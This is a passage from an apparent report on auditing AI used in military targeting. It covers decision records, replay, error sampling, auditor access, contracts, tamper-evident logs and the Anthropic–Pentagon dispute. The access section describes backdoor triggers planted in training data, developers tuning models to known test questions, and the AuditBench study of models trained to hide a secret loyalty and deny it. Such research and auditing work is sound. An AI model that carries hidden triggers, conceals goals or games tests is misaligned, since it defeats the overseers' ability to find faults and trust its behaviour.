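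The timing of audits also matters. *AI System Documentation*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which suggested documenting data at the design stage, auditing internally during testing, and bringing in an outside auditor at deployment or redeployment. Another commenter wanted a new audit after every major update. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, so auditors there could hardly start from scratch each time. They would need test sets and scripts they can rerun on the day a new version arrives.

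### What a decision record should hold

A prototype for the US Space Systems Command shows how a record can trace a recommendation through many pieces of software. The prototype takes in observations of objects in orbit, assesses whether the objects are hostile and recommends a response. Its seven subsystems use algorithms from many companies, universities and agencies. *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025) reports that the operator sees the final recommendation but knows nothing of the steps behind it. If one algorithm makes a mistake early on, nobody can easily tell which one it was.

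Their remedy is to have every algorithm publish its results as messages on a shared channel. Each message has its own identification number and lists the numbers of the messages it drew on, called its parents. It also carries a time, a data version and a hash, a short code computed from the content that will no longer match if someone alters the content. An engineer can trace a recommendation back through successive parents to the original sensor data. In the paper's example, she traces a newly discovered object back through several algorithms to the break-up of a satellite.

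The paper describes a plan, not a trial. In February 2025 the team still had to connect all the algorithms to the channel, and it gives no evidence that engineers found mistakes faster. The sample message also has no field for what the operator saw or did. A record of a target nomination needs both, as in this invented entry for the lorry:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
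| Input data and their age | Drone image from 04:06; intercepted call from 19:30 the evening before | Whether anyone relied on stale information |
| Model version and settings | Detector version 12, alert threshold 0.80; the language model's version and random settings | Whether reviewers had approved this version, and whether it gives the same result again |
| Prompt | The officer's question, the platform's standing instructions and any documents that the software attached | Whether the question suggested its own answer |
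| Output | "Missile launcher beside warehouse", third on the target list | Whether a later summary changed the meaning |
| Confidence | 0.90 | Whether alerts with this score are right nine times in ten |
| What the screen showed | A red box and the words "confirmed by signals", but no score | Whether the analyst could have noticed the doubt |
| Time spent | 11 seconds with the image open | Whether she had time for a real check |
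| Human action and reasons | Accepted at 04:10 by a named sergeant: "matches intercept" | Whether the reason was a good one |
| Later outcome | A lorry with a drainpipe, according to images taken two days later | How often nominations like this are wrong |

The age of the data needs its own entry because a message can be much newer than the observation it reports. In Pratti and colleagues' sample message, which uses illustrative values, the gap is more than 16 hours. An officer who looked only at the message's time would think the information was fresh.

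A screenshot is also worth saving because the detector's log may hold a middling score that the platform never displayed. Without the screenshot, an auditor might blame the analyst for ignoring uncertainty she could not see. The recorded viewing time is weaker evidence, since an image can stay open while the analyst is on the telephone, but 11 seconds is at least an upper limit on how long she looked.

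The name attached to an action must belong to one person. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a design principle from the US standards agency NIST that security-relevant actions should be traceable to whoever they were taken for. If the whole night shift shared a login, it would not identify which of them an action was taken for.

Units also have to keep records of the nominations that analysts rejected. If they keep only the accepted ones, an auditor can count the lorries that analysts mistook for launchers but not the launchers they wrongly rejected. Somebody also has to add the outcome to each record, which may become known only weeks after the analyst has moved to another case.

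### Replaying a nomination

An auditor replays a nomination by running the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the software and comparing the result with the original. *Requirement 9*, part of the non-profit Partnership on AI's standards for the software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk, calls for records that make this possible. Courts would keep the information about each defendant in a form that nobody can alter, so that an auditor can recalculate the score. The group argues that people can trust a system even if parts of it stay undisclosed, as long as its decisions can be reconstructed.

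For the lorry, the auditor starts by changing nothing. The detector should give a score of 0.90 again. If it gives 0.84, the record is incomplete, perhaps because other software shrank the image before the detector received it, and she has to find the missing step before going on. Once the results match, she changes one thing, notes the result and restores the original before making another change. She might find the following:

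| Change | Detector's score | Place on the target list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 3rd |
| Remove the intercepted call | 0.90 | 41st |
| Cover the tube in the image | 0.20 | Not listed |
| Use version 13 of the detector | 0.74 | Not listed |

The tube caused the alert, but the intercepted call determined its priority. If only the top 20 targets went to the commander that night, the lorry reached him because of a call that was almost nine hours old. The auditor can now ask why the software gave an old call so much weight, which is a setting that engineers can change. The last row shows that version 13 handles this image better, but not that it is the better detector overall, since it may miss real launchers that version 12 found.

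Changing one input at a time can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same result. Suppose the radar track or the call alone would have kept the lorry near the top of the list. Removing just one leaves the lorry there, so neither input seems to matter. The auditor has to remove both at once to see that the ranking depended on them.

An auditor cannot retest the sergeant on the same alert, because the sergeant now knows what was under the netting. The nearest substitute is to show the same screen to ten other analysts, mixed in with ordinary cases and without telling them the outcome. If eight of them accept the alert, the fault probably lies with the display or the training. If only one does, the auditor has more reason to look at the sergeant's own work.

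### Why language models are hard to replay

A replay works only if the unit kept everything that shaped the output. With a language model, that is more than the officer's question.

The most obvious risk to an audit is losing the version of the model that was used. A supplier may replace a model and withdraw the old one, or change it without changing its name. An auditor who repeats the original question would then be testing the new model instead of the one that was used. To avoid this, a force has to keep its own copy of the weights or have a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version running.

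Many systems also search a store of reports and attach the most relevant ones to the question before passing it to the model. If someone adds, corrects or deletes a report overnight, the same question may retrieve different documents the next day. The unit needs to keep the exact text the model received rather than just a list of titles, because a report can change while its title stays the same.

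Replaying a model's answer exactly also requires repeating any random draws used to produce it. Software usually generates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed, model and settings should produce the same draws. But answers can still differ with the same seed, or even with the random draws switched off. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times with the random draws off and got 80 different answers. Servers process several requests together, and the number of requests in a batch slightly changed how the computer rounded its sums. When the team rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A force that runs its own models could therefore replay answers exactly if it prepared to do so, though it might have to accept slower answers.

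When exact replay is impossible, an auditor can still run the question many times. If the model calls the lorry a launcher in 130 of 200 reruns, it probably does so between about 58 and 72 per cent of the time. The auditor then knows that the model often answers the same question differently, which the officer could not have known from one confident sentence. Reruns don't recover the original answer, so the unit still has to save it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, note that classical safety engineering expects a simple pass or fail, which engineers cannot give to systems whose outputs come from random draws. An auditor can instead check whether the rate of bad answers stays below an agreed limit.

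### What 300 clean nominations prove

An auditor estimates how common mistakes are by drawing a random sample of past nominations and finding out how many were wrong. Replaying cases one by one doesn't show this.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 cases at random from a list of 10,000 approved nominations and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is about 0.2 per cent if the error rate is 2 per cent, and about 5 per cent if the error rate is 1 per cent. Statisticians usually use 5 per cent as the cutoff, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, and 3/300 is 1 per cent.

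An error rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 100 wrong nominations in 10,000. At the 5,000 targets a day that the book *Project Maven* claims for the programme, it would mean 50 wrong targets a day. The auditor would need 3,000 cases without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor can establish the truth about each case, which is the hardest part in war. Suppose 240 of the 300 nominations prove sound, but nobody can check the other 60 sites because the buildings burned down or the enemy holds the ground. The auditor can leave those cases out and report an upper limit on the error rate of 3/240, or 1.25 per cent, but only if the 60 resemble the rest. They may well differ, since analysts may also have been unable to see those sites clearly before the strike. If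 all 60 were wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 20 per cent, so the auditor should report both figures.

Investigators also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the wrong nominations they examine, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 2 per cent on the error rate. They are most likely to misjudge a case when they rely on the same intelligence that led to the nomination, because they may repeat the original error and record the nomination as correct.

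The calculation depends on several other conditions:

- Every nomination on the list had the same chance of selection. A sample of the strikes with the best photographs is not random.
- The auditor drew cases one at a time from the whole list. If she picked ten days and took 30 cases from each, a fault that appeared only on certain days could escape her.
- The cases come from the conditions she wants to judge. If a new model arrived in the last month of a year, only about 25 of 300 cases spread evenly over that year will involve it, and 25 clean cases support a limit of just 12 per cent.

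An auditor also cannot find the launchers that the detector missed by sampling nominations, because missed launchers have no nominations. The auditor has to sample vehicles that the detector did not mark. In the open-country example, about one unmarked vehicle in 470 was a launcher, so a sample of 300 would have roughly an even chance of containing none. Measuring misses where launchers are rare requires thousands of cases, and it can take less work to park a few real launchers in the area and count how many the detector finds.

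### How much access does an auditor need?

Sampling and replay need only the system's inputs and outputs. An influential paper argues that auditors should have more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | A use with the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Try images with new netting, decoys and lorries |
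| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the activity of certain neurons | Look for unusual activity when the image shows a decoy |
| White-box | Sees all the weights and computations, and can retrain the model | Calculate which small change to an image would hide a launcher |
| Outside-the-box | Receives documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Discover that no training image showed a lorry with a pipe |

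One objection to black-box audits is that nobody can try every input. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that a detector ignores any missile launcher with a certain chequered patch on its roof. A black-and-white patch of five squares by five has about 34 million possible patterns, and an auditor who doesn't know of the patch has no reason to test any of them. If she has the model's weights, she can calculate for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would lower the detector's score, change the image slightly in that direction and repeat. This finds weaknesses far faster than guessing, but doesn't guarantee that she will find the patch. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide such a trigger from anyone who only queries the model, and for some kinds of model even from someone who has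 the weights.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can guard against this by keeping their test images secret, which doesn't require access to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box audits, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. If the detector flags a drainpipe in a test, auditors have observed that behaviour directly, whereas an explanation of the detector's weights can be mistaken.

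Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the advantage of seeing the weights depends heavily on the task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the first to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, and one intended to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

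The experiment tested what one fairly small agent could do with the tools it had. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a human specialist might have got more out of them. Even with the best tool, the agent was wrong in 42 per cent of its attempts, and that tool helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess.

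Queries alone can be enough to audit simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained 32 models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and planted one flaw in each of 24. In some, they made the model underestimate the risk for a certain group of patients. The auditor, a language model that could see only predictions, examined each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A short program written to look for just these kinds of flaw found all 24. In a side test on two unflawed neural networks, the language model described the networks only slightly more accurately when it could see their weights.

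The same auditor raised many false alarms. It reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check, and 60 per cent failed the check, mostly because the pattern was real but too small to count. A human auditor would have had to sort through all of them. The stroke models also had only 25 inputs, while a drone image has millions of pixels. Each planted flaw affected a sizeable share of patients, so the test did not show whether the auditor could find a trigger that works on one pattern in 34 million.

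An auditor of the launcher detector should begin with her own test images and the training records. The records may be the most useful for the effort, because she can use them to find what the training images lack and test the detector on those cases. She needs the weights if she suspects tampering or wants to know how an enemy could design a decoy. Whether the supplier will share the weights is a separate problem of secrecy and contracts.

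### From documents to an argument

Auditors need to know what a supplier claims before they can check it. A model card should set out these claims for a model, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset by explaining who collected the data, why, how and with what gaps. The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a slide deck from a Pentagon-funded research centre, recommends both as ways to satisfy the American "Traceable" principle. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly requires its staff to record the provenance of data from collection until the AI uses them, and to supply each model with information on its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

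Suppliers usually write the model cards for their own products and have the most to gain from a good result, so an auditor should ask whether anyone else has repeated the tests.

GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI tells auditors what else to request. For each of four areas (governance, data, performance and monitoring), it lists good practices, questions for the agency and the documents that would answer them. Under monitoring, for example, an auditor would look for a plan to detect declining performance and a record of what officials did when they found it. The framework serves all federal agencies, so it does not set an acceptable error rate for targeting systems. If the Pentagon never set one either, an auditor can report that as a failing in itself.

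A pile of documents does not show that a system is good enough. For that, engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries write an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim. The main claim for the detector might be that version 12 is acceptable for proposing launchers in open country by day, provided that an analyst confirms every alert from a second source. Three smaller claims could support it:

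- The detector finds at least 85 per cent of launchers in those conditions. The evidence is a test in which it found 360 of 400 that were not in its training data.
- Analysts reject most of the false alerts. The evidence is a trial with planted errors.
- Somebody will notice if the enemy changes its methods. The evidence is a weekly random sample of alerts and the name of an officer who can withdraw the detector.

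Laying out the argument this way shows an auditor which claims to challenge. If the analysts in the trial had two minutes for each alert and those in the field have 14 seconds, an auditor can reject the second claim without explaining the model's weights, however good the detector is.

The UK Ministry of Defence applies similar reasoning in its rules. It accepts that requirements for AI are often imprecise and its behaviour hard to predict, which makes assurance less certain. Where this uncertainty is too great, staff must not adopt the AI. Otherwise, they must match their assurance effort to the harm that a wrong output could do, and cover what happens when the system leaves its operating envelope, including because of enemy action.

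The ministry also lets staff argue that AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This is fair in principle, since human analysts make mistakes too, but the comparison requires knowing how often they do. It can also hide the effect of scale. If officers used to propose 20 targets a day and got 5 per cent wrong, they made one mistake a day, while software that proposes 1,000 a day with the same error rate makes 50.

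In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case, a type of assurance case, the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe, and they had left unresolved about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified. An assurance case for a targeting system could fail in the same way if its writers set out to justify a system that their superiors have already decided to use. An independent reviewer assigned to find reasons against the case's claims would reduce that risk.

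### What logging costs and how people respond

Every field in the lorry's record could be accurate and every hash could match, even though the sergeant had accepted a weak reason. *From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that, for software in general, a log cannot show whether a decision was justified. Someone has to read the record and judge it against a standard, and a force with millions of records but only three auditors will leave nearly all of them unread.

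Records are easier to keep at a headquarters than in the field. If each record takes up 5 megabytes, 5,000 nominations a day would fill 25 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But a forward unit with a radio link of 64 kilobits a second could send only about 140 records a day, even if it used the link for nothing else. It would have to store the rest and send them later, at the risk that the enemy destroys or captures the equipment first. Analysts' time is even scarcer. If typing a reason takes 30 seconds, 1,000 nominations a day need more than eight hours of typing. Software can record the version, time and inputs automatically, so a unit under pressure could ask for written reasons only for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

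People also behave differently when they know that someone will read what they write. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping, and one had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

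The respondents were civilians from an online panel, most with five years' experience or less, so the figures don't predict how many soldiers would do the same. But soldiers may have stronger motives to do so, because a frank entry could later appear in a disciplinary hearing. A sergeant who writes "not sure, but no time to check" gives an auditor the information she needs but puts himself at risk. After one colleague gets into trouble for such an entry, everyone on the shift may start writing "consistent with intelligence" for every target.

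An auditor can test analysts' written reasons by counting how often the same phrase recurs and by comparing the reasons with the times that the software recorded. A claim to have checked three sources is hard to believe if the image was open for 11 seconds. Another approach comes from civil aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A force could give similar protection to analysts who record honest doubts, while still punishing anyone who falsifies an entry.

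## How can auditors work with secret and privately owned systems?

Even a frank and complete record is useless to an auditor who isn't allowed to read it. Armed forces classify how they use a system, and companies keep its design a trade secret. Very few people can see both, but an auditor needs to, because the cause of a bad target nomination may lie in the model, in how people used it, or in a mismatch between the two.

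### Who can see what

In the United States, access to a system like the launcher detector looks roughly like this:

| Who | What they can see of the model | What they can see of its use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Whatever it built | Little or nothing | Classification |
| Military user | Outputs | Their own cases | Trade secrecy |
| Internal tester | Whatever the contract allows | Trials, and field results if units send them | Contract terms |
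| Inspector general | Company records, by subpoena | Most of the department's records | The defence secretary can stop some audits on national security grounds |
| Legislature | What companies hand over | Classified briefings, for some members | Executive privilege |
| Court | Evidence in the case | Evidence in the case, sometimes in private | The state secrets privilege |
| Public | Model cards and published research | Official summaries and journalism | Classification and trade secrecy |

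A vendor may never learn that its model has failed in service, even though it knows the most about how the model fails. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or technically enforce its usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government version of Claude includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. An auditor with the right clearance could use the scores to choose which cases to read first.

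Military users have the opposite problem. An analyst may notice that the detector keeps flagging drainpipes, but she can't find out whether its training images included any lorries with pipes.

Classification can even prevent a vendor's staff from examining their own product. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a model developed with classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, and staff must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher level. If British engineers retrain a commercial detector on secret images, the vendor's uncleared staff can no longer examine the retrained model.

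Secrecy can also hide ordinary mistakes. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

Congress may soon find it harder to get answers from federal contractors. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered them to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries, and to withhold communications it considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The White House says it is protecting executive privilege from congressional overreach. But the privilege exists to keep White House deliberations confidential,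 so it should not cover a supplier's test report on a launcher detector. A committee that asks for such a report may still have to wait while lawyers argue about it.

### What a contract can secure

A force can most easily get the access its auditors need before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The Pentagon missed this chance with Maven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites officials at NGA, the agency that ran the programme's computer vision, who said the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. The officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries. NGA is now adding performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts.

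Rights to data matter as much as performance targets. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies. In one, officials bought a tool that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with their state partners because they had not bought the right to. In another, officials saved time by using an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to run tests after the award. A force that bought its launcher detector in either of these ways might be unable to show an outside auditor the detector's alerts or make the supplier investigate them.

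A contract for the detector could avoid these problems with a few clauses:

- The force owns its images, alerts and logs, and may give them to an auditor.
- Testers may use their own images and keep them secret from the supplier.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, and keeps each old version available for several years so that auditors can replay past cases.
- The supplier discloses known faults and the sources of its training data.
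- A cleared evaluator may inspect the weights but may not pass trade secrets to competitors.

The second clause follows April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, which tells agencies to test with data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data in real use. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon would have to choose to follow it for targeting software.

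Auditors' access also depends on the type of agreement. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading AI companies "other transaction agreements" worth up to $200 million each. Most federal purchasing rules don't apply to these agreements, which makes them attractive to companies that rarely sell to the government. GAO has found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. Officials can still negotiate an audit clause, but they have to ask for it.

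The UK's written rules are stricter. The Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops, and warns teams that they may have to do extra checks where a supplier's evidence falls short. A supplier that builds on other companies' software must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the product. The ministry's rule on recording where data came from also applies to suppliers' data. The maker of a launcher detector could probably meet this rule, but the maker of a language model trained on much of the public internet probably could not, so a team that wanted such a model would need an exception.

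The British directive also recommends that contracts settle who owns the data, models and tests, and that teams check whether foreign export controls cover the data. A British force that buys an American detector but cannot import its training images may be unable to retrain it or find out what the images left out.

Buyers could learn these lessons from each other, but none of the four agencies was systematically recording them. The Pentagon agreed to start.

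### What Congress requires

Congress dealt with some of these matters in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, a commentary written just before it passed, picks out several sections that bear on auditing:

| Section | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies must track how well their AI performs, and develop model contract terms on data rights and compatibility with other systems | Agencies don't have to use the terms |
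| 6603 | Intelligence agencies must develop tests for publicly available models | The criteria, such as "efficacy", are general |
| 1513 | The Pentagon must create a framework for security risks, such as theft of or tampering with training data | Covers security, not how often a system is wrong |
| 1061 | The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives its autonomous weapons directive | Leaves out most advisory software |

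The first two sections would cover NGA, an intelligence agency, but not the Army, which now handles contracting for the Maven platform. A supplier could therefore face different terms for two parts of the same system.

The act also bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service. Toh points out that Congress placed no such restriction on targeting software, even though Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the Army. The Marine Corps reportedly calls the platform government-owned. Both descriptions could be right if the government owns the installation and the data while Palantir owns the code. An auditor would have to read the contract to learn which parts she may inspect.

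The most useful thing Congress could add to the act for fiscal 2027 is a requirement that the whole Pentagon use the model terms. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a narrower proposal, a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Reporting by suppliers would help if a company found a fault through its commercial customers. But a company that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot report most of what goes wrong there, so military users would have to report incidents too.

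### Cleared evaluators and public summaries

An evaluator independent of the builder and the user can examine both the model and its use if she has a security clearance and has promised the company confidentiality. The United States already has organisations of this kind. Its federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute, can receive secret government data and companies' private data because they don't compete with those companies. But they depend on government money, so staff at a centre that criticises a popular programme may worry about its next budget. Reporting to the inspector general or to Congress, rather than to the office that runs the programme, would reduce that pressure.

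Evaluators also need their clearances well in advance. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If an evaluator's vetting took as long and began the day a new model came out, the Pentagon might replace that model many times before she could examine it.

Afterwards, the evaluator can write her findings at several levels of secrecy. A full report on the launcher detector might include the fact that it finds 60 per cent of launchers under a certain kind of netting, which would be useful to an enemy. A version for congressional committees could give the range of results without naming the netting. A public version could include who tested the detector, how many past nominations they checked, how many were wrong, and whether the force fixed the faults.

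A public summary like this is better than nothing, but it can mislead. An overall detection rate of 90 per cent is true and reassuring, but it leaves out the problem with netting. The evaluator should therefore write the summary and say whether she found any conditions in which people should not rely on the system. The Pentagon's inspector general published a redacted evaluation of Project Maven in 2022, so this kind of release is possible. But that evaluation covered how the department managed its contracts, and the public still has no independent figure for how often Maven is wrong.

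### Records that nobody can secretly change

Some checks work even when the auditor can't read the records. The simplest uses a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record it came from. A common method, SHA-256, turns a record of any length into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same code.

A unit can link its records by including each hash in the next one:

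*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, H is the hash method, and the two bars mean that the software joins the previous hash and the new record before hashing them. Suppose a unit has 1,000 records, and someone changes number 400 so that the sergeant appears to have looked at the image for two minutes instead of 11 seconds. Hash 400 changes, and because each hash is part of the input to the next, so do hashes 401 through 1,000.

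If the forger controls the whole log, he can still recompute all 601 hashes in less than a second, and the chain will look valid. But if an inspector outside the unit already holds a copy of the original hash 1,000, the new one won't match it. A company called Surety has used a public version of this method since 1995, printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times*.

The inspector should receive new hashes often, since a forger can still rewrite anything added after the last hash she holds. Even a forward unit's slow radio link can send a hash in about four milliseconds. The unit should also add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who got hold of a hash could guess the contents of a short record and check each guess against the hash.

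### Proving which model gave the answer

A hash chain protects the record but doesn't show that the model named in it produced the output. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to check this without revealing the model. They wanted to let people confirm that an authority had fixed a rule in advance and applied that same rule to everyone. One of their examples is the American visa lottery, where applicants can't check whether the draw was fair.

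For the launcher detector, their method would work like this:

1. Before anyone uses the detector, the supplier sends the inspector a commitment to its weights. This is a short code, similar to a hash with a secret random number mixed in. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the supplier can't later claim that it stood for different ones.
2. When the detector scores an image, the system also makes a commitment to the image and records the score.
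3. The system then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that the committed weights, applied to the committed image, give exactly that score.
4. The inspector checks the proof with a short program. She learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights or the image.
5. If a court or an investigator later has the right to see more, the supplier and the force can open the commitments, and anyone can check that they match.

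The proof in step 3 can be short because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Software turns the whole calculation into a long list of equations and encodes them as polynomials, so that a single false step would make two of the polynomials differ. If the degree is a billion and the software compares them at one of about 10⁷⁷ points, picked at random, the chance that a false claim passes is less than 1 in 10⁶⁸. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the weights hidden.

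This would also help testers. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could give testers a careful, expensive version and soldiers a cheaper one. Proofs tied to one commitment would show that both groups had used the same weights.

The main drawback is the time needed to compute proofs. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That model is among the largest in published tests, but large open-weight models now have hundreds of billions of weights. A 2025 paper on another system, zkPyTorch, reported about 150 seconds for each small piece of text from a model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 200-piece answer would take more than eight hours. The same system needed only 2.2 seconds for an older image classifier, although drone images are much larger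 than the pictures in such tests. Proofs are therefore close to practical for some detectors, at least for a sample of alerts, but too slow for routine use with a large language model. Proving times have been falling, so this may change.

A force that holds the model's weights on its own computers can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash of the version that testers approved. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, which is worth using mainly when the supplier won't let the inspector or the force have the file.

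Neither tool can show that a record is true. If the sergeant writes "matches intercept" without looking at the intercept, the chain will preserve his false statement. If someone feeds the detector last week's image labelled with today's date, the proof will confirm the score for last week's image. The tools can't show that the records are complete either, because an analyst could ask a language model a question on another computer and log nothing. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that people keep for other reasons, such as the count of bombs that aircraft released. A strike with no matching nomination needs an explanation. Even a valid proof that version 12 gave the lorry a score of 0.90 doesn't show whether anyone should have attacked it.

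### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over who may set limits on the use of a model, but it also showed that neither side had a good way to check whether those limits were being followed. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The January 2026 memo that set the 30-day target for new models required officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

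Anthropic argued that it knew its models' weaknesses. It believed Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

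The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. A commander has reason to worry about this, since a model that refuses a task during a battle could lead to deaths.

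After talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no specific reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but it dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

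A D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

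The rulings apply to separate laws, so both stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

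The judges did not have to decide who would check the limits. Had the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two exceptions, the company could not have known whether soldiers kept to them. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, and few outsiders could review their decisions. In both cases, the limit's effectiveness depends on how much access an independent auditor has.

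An auditor could also have tested whether the Pentagon's fear was justified. Hashing the weights on delivery and again later would reveal any change, and a trial of several hundred authorised tasks would show how often Claude refused them. These checks would not rule out hidden behaviour trained into the model before delivery, but every supplier of opaque models poses that risk, including those that replaced Anthropic.

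### From one supplier to eight

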